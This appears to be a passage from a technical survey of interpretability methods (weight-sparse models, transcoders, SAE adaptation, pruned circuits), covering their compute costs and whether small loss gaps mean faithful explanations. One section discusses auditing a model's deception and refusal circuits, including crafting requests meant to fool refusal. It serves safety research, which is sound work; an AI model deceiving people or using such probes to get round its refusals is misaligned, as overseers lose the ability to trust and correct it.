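Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small in this way and kept 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the original number. The loss was 3.90 nats at first and 3.44 after they fine-tuned the remaining weights. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The factored model needed 20.6 million tokens of text and the model trained from scratch needed 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the text GPT-2 had already been trained on. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the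 other two, removing the factored model's circuits hurt performance, but removing those found in the model trained from scratch did little or no harm.

This looks like a more practical way to get a sparse version of an existing model, but it keeps a third of the weights rather than one in a thousand, so the units have many more connections to follow. The fine-tuning also aimed at predicting text well and never compared the result with the original GPT-2, so the factored model may have drifted away from it. An obvious next experiment would be to add either the hybrid passes that the OpenAI team used or a KL term against the original. The method has worked for single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B.

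### Bridging only the behaviour that matters

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so the OpenAI team don't expect to make a sparse copy of a frontier model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways forward: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train readable models. The team would also like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and look for circuit patterns that may recur in stronger models.

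For frontier models, they propose training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They suggest the result could support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

To study refusal, for example, researchers would collect harmful and harmless requests, use them to train a sparse model with bridges to the dense one, and extract the circuit that separates the two kinds of request. The circuit might show that the dense model responds mainly to certain words and only a little to the user's intent. Researchers could then test this by steering the dense model through the bridge and by writing new requests that should fool it. Correct predictions of this kind would be valuable even if the sparse model explained nothing else.

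A narrow training set also makes it easier for the sparse model to match the dense one for the wrong reasons. If every harmful request in the set mentions a weapon, a sparse model that only detects mentions of weapons will agree with the dense model every time, whatever else the dense model uses. Comparing the two models at each layer rules out some of these shortcuts, because the sparse activations must also reconstruct the dense ones, but it can't reveal a mechanism that none of the examples activates.

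This is a serious limit when studying deception. Researchers would need to find and recognise examples of the dense model deceiving someone. A sparse model trained on those examples could show how the dense model produces known kinds of deception, but it couldn't rule out others. A safety case would therefore need separate evidence that the examples cover the situations that matter.

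## What does this kind of training cost?

Replacement-aware training can take less than 0.001% as much compute as pretraining the model, or hundreds of times as much. The trained model may also need more compute each time it runs, and it may perform worse at its task.

### A common scale

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Gemma 2 2B makes a convenient yardstick because several of the experiments used it. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report, it has about 2.6 billion weights and saw 2 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about

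$$6 \times 2.6\cdot 10^{9} \times 2\cdot 10^{12} \approx 3.1\cdot 10^{22}$$

operations, not counting the larger model that served as its teacher. The table compares several methods on this scale. Its compute figures are estimates, except for the weight-sparse factor, which the OpenAI team reported for their small models.

| Method | Extra training compute | Extra compute when running | Capability lost |
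|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model to one existing SAE | Under 0.001% of pretraining | None without the SAE, about 1.5% with it | About 1 to 4 points on MMLU with the SAE in place |
| Pretraining with transcoders, 16,384 features per layer | 13% to 75% | None if the MLPs run | Unknown |
| The same, 262,144 features per layer | 200% to 1,200% | None if the MLPs run | Unknown |
| Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times a dense model's | 100 to 1,000 times | None, because the comparison is at equal capability |

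Chen and colleagues report that, with the SAE in place, the adapted 2B, 9B and 27B models scored 3.5, 4.3 and 0.8 points below the originals on MMLU. Adaptation had recovered only 0.4 to 1.6 points of the loss caused by inserting the SAE. With the SAE removed, the adapted 9B model still scored below the original, but the adapted 2B and 27B models scored slightly above theirs.

With the SAE that Gao and colleagues inserted, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. If a model has to run with its replacement modules in place, this drop in performance can matter far more than the compute needed to adapt the model.

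### Adapting a finished model

Chen and colleagues trained most of their adapters on 15 million tokens, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped. They also timed the method against end-to-end SAEs, which leave the model alone and learn from its predictions. These are the hours each method needed to reach a given loss with the SAE inserted:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Ordinary SAE plus adapted model | Ordinary SAE alone | End-to-end SAE |
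|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 59 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 | not reached | 243 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.55 | 107 | not reached | not reached |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | not reached | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 | not reached | 156 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | not reached | 213 |

On Gemma, adaptation's advantage over end-to-end training grows from threefold to twentyfold as the target gets stricter. The adaptation time stays at 12 hours because Chen and colleagues first adapted the model when the SAE was a tenth of the way through its training. That adapted model already beat every target down to 2.57. On Llama, the advantage shrinks as the target gets stricter, and end-to-end training eventually reaches a lower loss than adaptation.

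The end-to-end SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage. They were still improving after more than a week, and Chen and colleagues didn't tune the SAEs' learning rate. A better rate might have shortened the 243 hours considerably.

Much of the difference comes from backward passes through the language model. An end-to-end SAE needs one for every training token, 2 billion in the Gemma experiment, while the adapters need them for only 15 million. Ordinary SAE training needs only a forward pass, which can stop at the SAE's layer, and several SAEs can share the resulting activations. End-to-end training needs two full forward passes and a backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. Karvonen calculates that for six SAEs at a model's middle layer, collecting the activations can therefore take up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$ times as much compute as in ordinary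 training.

Karvonen's own method, which fine-tunes the SAE on the last 25 million training tokens, also avoids most of this. In one comparison, it took about half as long as full end-to-end training and slightly less time than adapting the model. Shorter training time is therefore not a reason to prefer changing the model over changing the SAE.

### The ten-million-fold saving

Chen and colleagues estimate that their method is $10^7$ times faster than training a model and its SAEs together from scratch, as Lai and Heimersheim did. They divide the tokens used in pretraining by the tokens used for adaptation, and then divide by the share of weights that they trained:

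$$\frac{6\cdot 10^{12}}{15\cdot 10^{6} \times 0.03} \approx 1.3\cdot 10^{7}.$$

The 6 trillion tokens are a mistake for this model. With the 2 trillion that Google reports, the ratio falls to about 4.4 million.

Dividing by 0.03 also exaggerates the saving. Freezing a weight saves only the computation of its own gradient, about two of the six operations. The text still runs forward through the frozen weights, and the gradient must still pass back through frozen layers to reach the adapters. Comparing the predictions with the original model's requires another forward pass, which takes about as much compute as freezing saves. A token of adaptation therefore takes about as much compute as a token of pretraining, and the saving in compute is closer to 130,000-fold.

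Even this figure includes all of the pretraining compute in the total for the alternative. That is appropriate for someone who wants to study an existing model and would otherwise have to train a new one. A company that is about to train a model anyway would need extra compute only for the SAEs and their gradients, which might be a fraction of the compute for pretraining. The comparison also assumes that both methods produce equally good results, but nobody has tested them on the same model.

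### Why scattered zeros are expensive

The models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* take far more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability, even though 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero and multiplying by zero is unnecessary.

Part of the reason is the design of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most language models. Nvidia's widely used H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its Tensor Cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The blocks can be as large as 128 by 256, or 32,768 entries. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered evenly, a block of that size contains about 33 of them. Practically no block is empty, so the chip can't skip any.

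The alternative is to pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on the slower units. Based on peak speeds, this should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but the OpenAI team found that it was faster only below 1%. Fetching scattered numbers from memory is also slow. Some GPUs can take advantage of a regular pattern of two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles the speed.

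Training adds further dense work:

- The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two dense matrices, and the method needs all of it to decide which weights to keep.
- The optimizer's two running averages per weight also stay dense, and discarding most of them made training worse.
- The model becomes sparse only gradually, which takes up the first 80% of training for the largest and sparsest models.

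Some of this is fixable. For example, the team also tried making the model sparse within a few steps, and the final loss was similar. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could never match the efficiency of dense arithmetic, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately.

If the sparse model is only a stand-in for the dense model, the company can keep running the dense model with no extra compute. The sparse model then needs to run only when someone studies it, but training it still takes a lot of compute.

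### An estimate for pretraining with transcoders

With no published run to go by, the cost of having transcoders in every layer during pretraining can only be estimated. In Gemma 2 2B, a transcoder's encoder takes in a vector of 2,304 numbers and its decoder puts one out. With $m$ features, each of these matrices has $2{,}304\,m$ weights. The 26 layers together therefore need

$$P = 2 \times 2{,}304 \times m \times 26$$

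weights, ignoring the biases. For $m = 16{,}384$ this is about 2.0 billion, and for $m = 262{,}144$ about 31 billion. The MLP's internal width doesn't enter, because a transcoder imitates only the MLP's output. Even the smaller transcoder, with 75 million weights per layer, is slightly larger than the MLP it imitates, which has about 64 million.

Under the procedure described earlier, training runs the MLPs and the transcoders on every token, so their costs add up. At six operations per weight, the model itself takes about 16 billion operations per token:

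| Features per layer | Transcoder weights | Added operations per token, dense arithmetic | Added operations per token, sparse arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.0 billion | 12 billion (75%) | 2 billion (13%) |
| 262,144 | 31 billion | 188 billion (1,200%) | 31 billion (200%) |

The last column uses a result from Gao and colleagues. When only a few features are active, the decoder and nearly every step of the backward pass can skip the rest. Only the encoder's forward pass stays dense, because it has to compute every feature's value to find the largest ones. This cuts the compute by up to a factor of six. Inactive features are much easier to skip than the zeros in a weight-sparse model, because they remove whole rows or columns of a matrix.

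Storing each weight and its two running averages at four bytes each also takes about 380 GB of memory for the larger transcoders, compared with 31 GB for the model. Sparse arithmetic doesn't reduce this.

Updating the transcoders less often would save little compute once the arithmetic is sparse, because most of what remains is the encoder's forward pass. Leaving the transcoders out of most of training saves more. Using them for only the last tenth of the tokens would add about 1.3% to the total compute for the smaller set and about 20% for the larger set, plus the compute needed to fit them at the start.

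That initial fit takes fairly little compute. Fitting the smaller set to a finished Gemma 2 2B on 40 billion tokens, the number used in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, would take roughly 1% to 2% of the model's pretraining compute. Training the two together takes a lot of compute mainly because pretraining uses 50 times as many tokens.

Using the pruned MLPs from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* as the replacement could take even less compute. In a model of this size, the extra matrices would have only 138 million weights in total and would add about 5% to training compute, even if they were present throughout training. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another option, in which a few linear transformations are active at a time instead of a few features. Anthropic found it more compute-efficient than transcoders, but researchers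 would still need something like an SAE to describe what the transformations act on.

The transcoders add no computation when the finished model runs with its MLPs in place. If the smaller transcoders replaced the MLPs, the model would need about a quarter less arithmetic per token than the original, because the decoders need almost none. With the larger transcoders, it would need more than six times as much as the original.

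### Could it wait until late in training?

Research on quantization-aware training (QAT) gives some idea of how late in training the transcoders could be introduced. In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, Dremov, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that the best share of training for QAT varies, and isn't always the tenth that worked best for Liu and colleagues. They ran 757 QAT experiments on models with 86 million to 759 million weights, then checked their predictions on a model with 2.2 billion.

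The best share grew with the number of training tokens per byte of the quantized model. For $D$ tokens, $N$ weights and $B$ bits per weight, their simplest fit is equivalent to

$$f^* \approx \exp\left(-\frac{6.73}{\ln S}\right), \qquad S = \frac{D}{N \cdot B/8}.$$

For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 2B, this gives about 16% if the model trains on 50 billion tokens and about 40% if it trains on 2 trillion. The fit is rough, with an average error of 9 percentage points.

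The share of training spent on QAT matters more when the approximation is more drastic. The 2.2-billion-weight model, trained on 49 billion tokens with 4-bit weights, had a perplexity of 11.5 whether QAT took up 10% or 27% of training. With 1-bit weights, perplexity was 13.5 at 10% and 13.0 at 38%. In the most extreme 1-bit cases, using 10% instead of the best share wasted about half of the compute.

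Nobody appears to have tested this on transcoders, so applying it to them is an inference. A full stack of sparse modules damages a model more than 4-bit rounding does, so the 1-bit results are probably a better guide than the 4-bit ones. They would suggest a late phase of perhaps 40% of training rather than 10%. With sparse arithmetic, a phase of that length would add about 5% to the training compute for the smaller transcoders and 80% for the larger ones.

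However, QAT takes almost no longer per token than ordinary training, while training with the larger transcoders would take 3 to 13 times as much compute. Dremov and colleagues point out that such an overhead shifts the best division of the budget towards ordinary training. For large dictionaries, a shorter late phase could therefore use a fixed budget better, even if it leaves a larger loss gap.

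They also found that with 4 or 6 bits it is better to start QAT before the learning rate begins its final decline. In most of those runs, this saved the equivalent of 9% to 17% of the training tokens. At 1 bit, the earlier start usually made the result worse. It probably helps at 4 and 6 bits because rounding erases the small adjustments a model makes at the end of ordinary training. Transcoders might erase such adjustments too, but starting earlier would also mean fitting them to an MLP that is still changing quickly.

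## Does a small loss gap mean that the replacement computes the same thing?

Replacement-aware training uses most of its extra compute to shrink the loss gap, but a small gap only shows that the outputs nearly match. Many computations give the same outputs on a limited set of inputs. Doubling a number and squaring it give the same result for 0 and 2, but for 3 they give 6 and 9. When several computations fit the training data, the other terms in the loss determine which one the replacement module learns. The main such term is usually a sparsity penalty, which favours the computation with the fewest active features, whether or not the network works that way.

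Replacing a network one layer at a time leaves fewer ways to get the right output by the wrong computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a short and explicitly preliminary note from Anthropic, compares this to sorting a list. If two sorting programs have to match in memory after every step, they probably use the same algorithm. A transcoder likewise has to produce the right output after every MLP. But it can still compute a single layer's output the wrong way, even when the right computation is as simple as taking an absolute value.

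### A transcoder that memorizes one input

The network in the note is one layer that replaces every number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the features one would hope for, one for each ReLU term. Olah then made one input appear again and again, in about 5% of the data:

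$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, \dots).$$

The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ and produces $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

When $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorized feature has an activation of 1 at $p$, because $p \cdot x$ is 3. Its output is exactly $p$, which is correct because $p$ has no negative numbers. The solution with a separate feature for each number needs three active features at this point, because three numbers are nonzero, while the memorized solution needs only one. The memorized feature does no harm on most other inputs. If only one or two of the first three numbers are nonzero, $p \cdot x$ is at most 2 and the feature stays off.

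The features for the three separate numbers remained, but their input directions had rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$. Olah calls the new feature a *datapoint feature*. It would correctly describe a network that had memorized $p$, as language models probably do with some texts. But this network treats $p$ like any other input, so the description is false even though the output at $p$ is perfect.

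The error shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first number drops to 0.9, the network gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$. The datapoint feature has an activation of $2.9 - 2 = 0.9$, so on its own it gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

Datapoint features form only when there is both repetition in the training data and pressure towards sparsity. When Olah varied the two, the amount of memorization depended on their product. Transcoders for language models are trained under strong pressure towards sparsity, on web text full of repeated licences, menus and legal notices. Removing duplicates from that text should reduce memorization, though common phrases will always repeat.

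### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The example suggests a remedy. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix of its slopes, $J_{ij} = \partial y_i / \partial x_j$, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. At $p$, in the first three dimensions, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

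The outputs agree, so the ordinary loss is zero, but six of the nine slopes are off by 1. *Jacobian matching* adds the squared difference to the transcoder's loss. For a layer that reads and writes vectors of 2,304 numbers, each Jacobian has 5.3 million entries per token, far too many to compute at every step. A random vector $v$ of independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 gives the same penalty on average:

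$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2 .$$

Each product on the right is the slope in a single direction and takes little computation. In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

Olah describes two problems with matching the network's Jacobian. First, a transcoder can artificially improve the match by adding features that have large weights and very negative biases, so that they are barely active but have steep slopes. The sparsity penalty hardly affects these features if it depends on the size of activations instead of their number. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian contains one large component for that feature and perhaps nine small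 ones that are by-products of superposition. A readable module should leave out the small ones.

Replacement-aware training could include the same penalty and use its gradient to update the network too. ExpO, which Plumb and colleagues used to make linear explanations accurate, already does something close to this, because it compares the network and the explanation at random points around each input. A joint loss that compares only outputs at the training inputs doesn't penalize differences at these surrounding points.

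### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since a feature in one layer can write to all later ones. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

which is true if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is $+1$ or $-1$. The first layer has four neurons, such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, that detect the differences. The second has one neuron, which adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

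A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The sparsity penalty explains this, because it increases little or not at all when an active feature also writes to later layers, while a new feature in the second layer adds a full penalty of its own. The resulting diagram has one step where the network has two, and it doesn't represent a neuron that the network needs.

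### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Nobody knows the right features of a language model in advance, but a replacement can be compared with the network's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) makes this comparison using 13 openly available transcoders, two of them cross-layer, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

These models have *gated* MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

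$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\,x, \quad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}\,x .$$

The function $\sigma$ returns large positive numbers almost unchanged, so a strongly active neuron computes roughly $g_i u_i$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, the neuron responds most to the direction $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ when $u_i$ is positive and to $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ when it is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, each with an input direction and an output direction, like a transcoder feature.

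A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose input and output directions both match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. These features form a separate cluster in most of the transcoders, which suggests that the category is real, though the exact cutoff is a matter of choice.

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but are active much more often than other features. With a cutoff of 0.6, two-thirds of the way through the model, they made up 8.9% of the features in one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B and accounted for 63.8% of all feature activity. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. With the stricter cutoff of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the layers, their share of activity is lower, from 14% to 59%, and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Early layers usually have fewer neuron features.

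A transcoder that copies neurons at least describes real parts of the network. It is less clear what its other features describe, and Shabalin and Piotrowski examined those features in three ways.

One test again used the Jacobian. For each token, it compared the transcoder's matrix of slopes with the MLP's by cosine similarity, where 1 would mean that the two are proportional. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. In late layers, pruning the MLP to an equal number of neurons did better than the transcoder. This comparison favours neurons somewhat, since an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. But a feature that correctly described a combination of neurons should also have contributed, and few seem to have.

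They also trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer with different random starting weights, and counted the features of one that had a close match in the other. With 64 active features per token, the results were:

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Share of activity from features found in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
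| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide only doubled the number of features that recurred across training runs. In the largest transcoder, roughly 98% of the features appeared in only one run. If a company trained its model to fit such a transcoder, the model would be adapting mostly to features that would have been different with another random seed.

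But this result depends on how the transcoder was trained. With a JumpReLU activation function and 262,000 features, 67,000 features appeared in both runs, and only about 13,000 features in each run were neuron features. So at least 54,000 features were stable without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these features, which weaken the paper's broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

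The last comparison was between the features' input directions and their values at the start of training. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions have a cosine similarity of nearly zero. In a TopK transcoder, the input directions of neuron features had become unrelated to their starting directions, but those of the other features still had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. A good part of what looks like a learned direction in these other features was therefore left over from the random initialization. The JumpReLU transcoder differed here too, since most of its active features had moved far from their starting directions.

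When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's input directions to those of neurons, training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two transcoders can therefore have the same loss but very different features, so we can't tell from the loss which is the better description. For replacement-aware training, initializing from neurons is an easy way to tie a transcoder to parts the network really has.

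### Why a worse reconstruction can predict better

In Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons corrected by a learned matrix beat transcoders on KL divergence but reconstructed the MLP's output much worse. The two measures can disagree because reconstruction error includes errors in directions that later layers don't use. Suppose an MLP's output varies in two directions, one with a variance of 9 that later layers don't use and one with a variance of 1 that they do. A module that captures all of the first direction and half the variance of the second leaves only 5% of the variance unexplained, but it distorts the predictions. A module that captures only the second direction leaves 90% unexplained but doesn't change the predictions.

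The experiments fit this account. Adding a linear path from the layer's input to the transcoder, and then an extra term for each neuron, improved the reconstruction but left the KL divergence about the same. So some of what a transcoder learns in order to reconstruct the output makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

But the comparison isn't quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the matrix partly on KL divergence, and the published transcoders had no such fine-tuning. Karvonen narrowed the loss gap of sparse autoencoders with a short fine-tuning of this kind, which might help transcoders too. The matrix may also help partly by correcting the scale of the MLP outputs, since Gemma 3 normalizes them and pruning disrupts that normalization.

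Neurons also have a causal role in at least one case. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The transcoders contained neuron features for these neurons, and removing the contributions of those features lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing less aligned features that wrote to the same part of the vector had no strong effect.

Transcoders still do better than neurons at reconstruction and at finding specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for the best neurons. An ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B reached only 2.6%, so this advantage also depends on the training method. Neurons are about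 as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but at moderate activations they respond to a wider mix of things. Google's transcoders for Gemma also account for more of the influence in circuit diagrams with 10 to 100 active features per token.

A transcoder may therefore be more useful for finding out whether a concept can be read from a layer, and the neurons may be more useful for finding out what the layer does with it. These tests concern small changes around ordinary inputs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not systematically compare larger interventions. Nearly all of their results also come from dense models, while most of the leading open models now divide their MLPs into separate experts.

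### Circuits that pruning creates

Weight-sparse models avoid this problem in principle, because people read the model's own weights rather than a module that imitates them. But a complete model is too large to read, so OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* prunes it to a small circuit for each task. That circuit is also a replacement for the model, and the search for it rewards low task loss and few nodes. Jacob Drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the finding that these circuits are small and look readable, then tested whether they show what the full model does.

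The clearest warning that a small loss gap can mislead came from a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the target word is "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 95% for the target word. The real task took only about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but a reader shown only the 30 nodes couldn't tell that the full model doesn't follow the rule.

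Searching over subsets of nodes can create new behaviour even though pruning changes no weights, because each choice of nodes to delete produces a different function. There are about $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000, and earlier work that Drori cites found that networks with random weights contain subsets that do well on image tasks.

Drori also compared individual nodes before and after pruning. In the full model, an attention head that helps choose the pronoun attends from the last token to the name. The circuit diagram leaves out this step, which the full model relies on. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attends to every token equally. It still recovers the name's gender because the remaining value nodes are active almost only at names, so averaging over the whole sentence preserves that information.

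Other nodes had different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was negative at female names in the circuit but positive at male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question or a statement.

The most practical test concerned new prompts. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people have opposite genders, where two rules work equally well:

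| Rule | Rita, then Alex | Rita, then Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Use the gender of the first name | her | her |
| Use the opposite gender to the second name | her | him |

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, because they had found the second rule. All 77 fitted the task well, and their losses didn't show which ones used the model's rule.

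LayerNorm's rescaling helps pruned circuits match the full model's output without doing the same computation, because a node's effect depends on its share of the vector. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 to the score of the right word in a vector of length 10. Their combined share is $2/10$. If pruning keeps two of the nodes and shrinks the vector to a length of 1, their share is $0.2/1$, so two nodes now have the same effect as 20 did. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scaling doesn't fully solve the problem, since it improved the results on same-gender sentences in a model of width 3,072 but worsened them in one of width 1,024.

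Drori cautions that the results show a problem with the pruning method and have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. They also come from two-layer models trained on simple stories. In an important difference from the OpenAI experiments, Drori set deleted nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas the OpenAI team set them to their average values. Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

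### More than one circuit for the same task

The same problem occurs in models that aren't weight-sparse. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched an ordinary GPT-2 for circuits that identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total. Both got every example right, but they had only 96 connections in common.

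They conclude that the model contains many coexisting mechanisms for the task, and that a circuit is one valid account among several. Their results are also consistent with Drori's less generous reading, that the search assembles circuits by choosing what to delete. With only the first circuit removed, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Unless the 96 shared connections are essential, the second circuit seems to work only when the rest of the model is removed.

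Testing on new examples would catch some of these errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) scores circuits by whether they give the same answers as the intact model on held-out prompts, including its mistakes, and also compares them with circuits from published analyses. The first score would have exposed the wrong pronoun rule, as long as the held-out prompts included same-gender sentences. But it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same answer on every test prompt.

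### Ablations that are harder to satisfy

Several proposals still delete parts of the model but make the test stricter. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), replacing a deleted node's activations with zeros or averages pushes the model into unfamiliar states, and the resulting circuit may show how the remaining parts compensate. The paper instead inserts activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different right answer, such as one with the genders swapped. These activations push the model toward the wrong answer, and the circuit has to outweigh them.

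A commenter on Drori's post described a deeper problem with deleting everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two nodes outside it add $+3$ and $-3$ to the score of "he". Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can discard them as irrelevant, even though deleting only one would change the odds of "he" by a factor of about 20. A search over many nodes can look for sets whose effects cancel in this way.

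The commenter's remedy is to delete random subsets of the remaining nodes, or to let an adversary choose the subset that raises the loss most. If $C$ is the circuit and $R$ the rest of the model, the requirement becomes

$$f_{C \cup S}(x) \approx f(x) \quad \text{for every subset } S \subseteq R .$$

Ordinary pruning checks only the case in which $S$ is empty. With 100 nodes in $R$ there are about $10^{30}$ cases, too many to try, so one needs random samples or an adversary. The adversary needs limits, or it will exploit accidental noise and break even a faithful circuit. In the commenter's version, it has to make the same choice for a whole batch of texts.

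Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this requirement into training. They left a 67-million-parameter language model unchanged and wrote each of its weight matrices, apart from the embeddings, as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .$$

A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every piece by a number $m_c$ between its importance and 1, and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can be removed, kept or scaled to anything in between. The predictions should stay the same for every combination of these multipliers. Training picks some combinations at random, and an adversary finds others by gradient ascent on the change in predictions.

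The final decomposition used about 205 of its roughly 10,000 active pieces per token. With all the pieces judged unimportant switched off, the loss was 2.94 nats, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The adversary made a much larger difference:

| Steps the adversary may take | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

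A description with a loss gap of 0.23 nats thus fails when someone searches hard enough for a bad combination, even though its training included such attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a faithful description has to withstand every attack, which leaves open how many attack steps it should withstand.

The same weakness could affect a network trained with transcoders in every layer. If training only runs the network with every MLP replaced, an early transcoder can leave out something that a later one puts back. The errors then cancel, and the loss gap looks small. A 26-layer network has about 67 million possible combinations of original MLPs and transcoders, and this training covers only one of them. Replacing a random set of layers at each training step would penalize such cancellation and take about as much compute as replacing them all. Choosing the set adversarially would be a stricter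 test, but the search would take extra forward and backward passes at every step.

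## Does the match hold on inputs outside the training data?

Researchers mostly measure faithfulness on ordinary text, but a safety auditor cares about rare requests, deliberate attacks and situations nobody anticipated. Faithfulness can depend heavily on the inputs. Many of Drori's pruned circuits matched the full model but stopped matching it when both people in a sentence had the same gender.

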